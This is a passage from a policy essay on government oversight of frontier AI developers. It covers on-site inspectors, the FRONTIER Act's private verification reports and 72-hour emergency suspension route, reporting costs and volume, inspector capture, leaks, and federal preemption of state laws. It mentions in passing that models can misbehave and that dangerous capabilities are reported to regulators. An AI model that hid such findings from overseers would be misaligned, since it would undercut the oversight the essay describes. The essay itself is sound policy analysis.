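A resident inspector at an AI company could ask about a model without already knowing its name. She could see the schedule of training runs, notice a new model in the company's internal tools and ask the people using it. This would shorten every part of the delay, because she might notice what the staff overlooked, wouldn't need the company's lawyers to classify what she found, and would already understand the background.

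The nuclear comparison also fails because engineers know fairly well what a healthy reactor looks like, and the NRC can compare a plant with its licence. AI companies have no licence setting out how a model should behave, and much of the evidence is in logs, so an on-site inspector without access to them would be nearly useless. Bank supervision is a closer match, because examiners also use records and conversations to oversee a changing business. But bank examiners have accounting rules and decades of experience with failing banks to guide them.

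The FRONTIER Act has a private version of this idea. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments that include internal models. At least every six months, the organisation would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. That timing is valuable because it would stop the company from removing the most informative evidence before officials saw it, as Anthropic did with METR's public report.

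Six months is a long time at the current pace, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a faster route for emergencies. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The states have no comparable procedure for stopping a danger once they hear about it.

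### Cost, volume and staff

Companies object first to the cost. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer makes an inventory of its internal models. If the reports needed ten full-time employees at $1 million each a year, they would cost $10 million a year. Anthropic earned that much every 160 minutes in the first half of 2026. The burden would be heavier for small companies, which is a reason to scale the duties by company size.

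The danger of too many reports is more serious. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad or vague definitions would hide the important cases among trivial ones, and that deadlines which assume a full investigation would produce unreliable accounts. Regulators could ask for a few sentences at first and the analysis later, as Moran's bill broadly does. For minor misbehaviour, they could require a monthly count with details of only the worst cases. A sudden rise in the count would alert regulators without requiring them to read thousands of forms.

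A harder objection to answer is that governments lack people who could understand the reports. New York's office had one full-time employee in September. But there are few companies to inspect. Two inspectors at each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members would make a team of twelve, though they would need specialists to support them. Fees on developers could pay for this, as fees on banks pay for the OCC, which can also offer higher salaries than most federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the review of reports separately.

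### Leaks and divided loyalties

A government office holding every developer's worst findings would be an obvious target for spies. Officials can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company and keeping only their conclusions. A report that a model can help make a virus doesn't have to name the virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, dozens of state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and internal-risk summaries, and each additional office would be another place where they could leak.

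Inspectors may also come to see things as the company does. A confidential 2009 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks. After Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant run for several extra weeks largely to save its owner money. To limit this, NRC inspectors generally can't stay at one site for more than seven years, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. AI companies could offer an inspector several times a government salary, so a longer wait might make sense.

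Outside evaluators such as METR also have this problem, because they depend on invitations from developers. An inspector with a legal right of access has less reason to please the developer.

### State and federal rules

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing their own requirements for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in their summary. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules. Companies have a reasonable complaint about reporting the same incident three times on three deadlines.

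But more than one government office can receive the same form. Under the bill, California's attorney general could opt in to receive the reports, which companies would have to file within 72 hours instead of the 15 days California allows now. The state might be better informed, even though it could no longer write its own rules.

The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. If the state laws lost their force as soon as the bill passed, there might be no mandatory incident reporting for half a year. Trahan's rewrite would lower that risk because it would override only weaker state laws. It would also keep a second set of officials reading the reports if the federal office lost its staff or its independence, which is a real possibility after what happened to CAISI this year.
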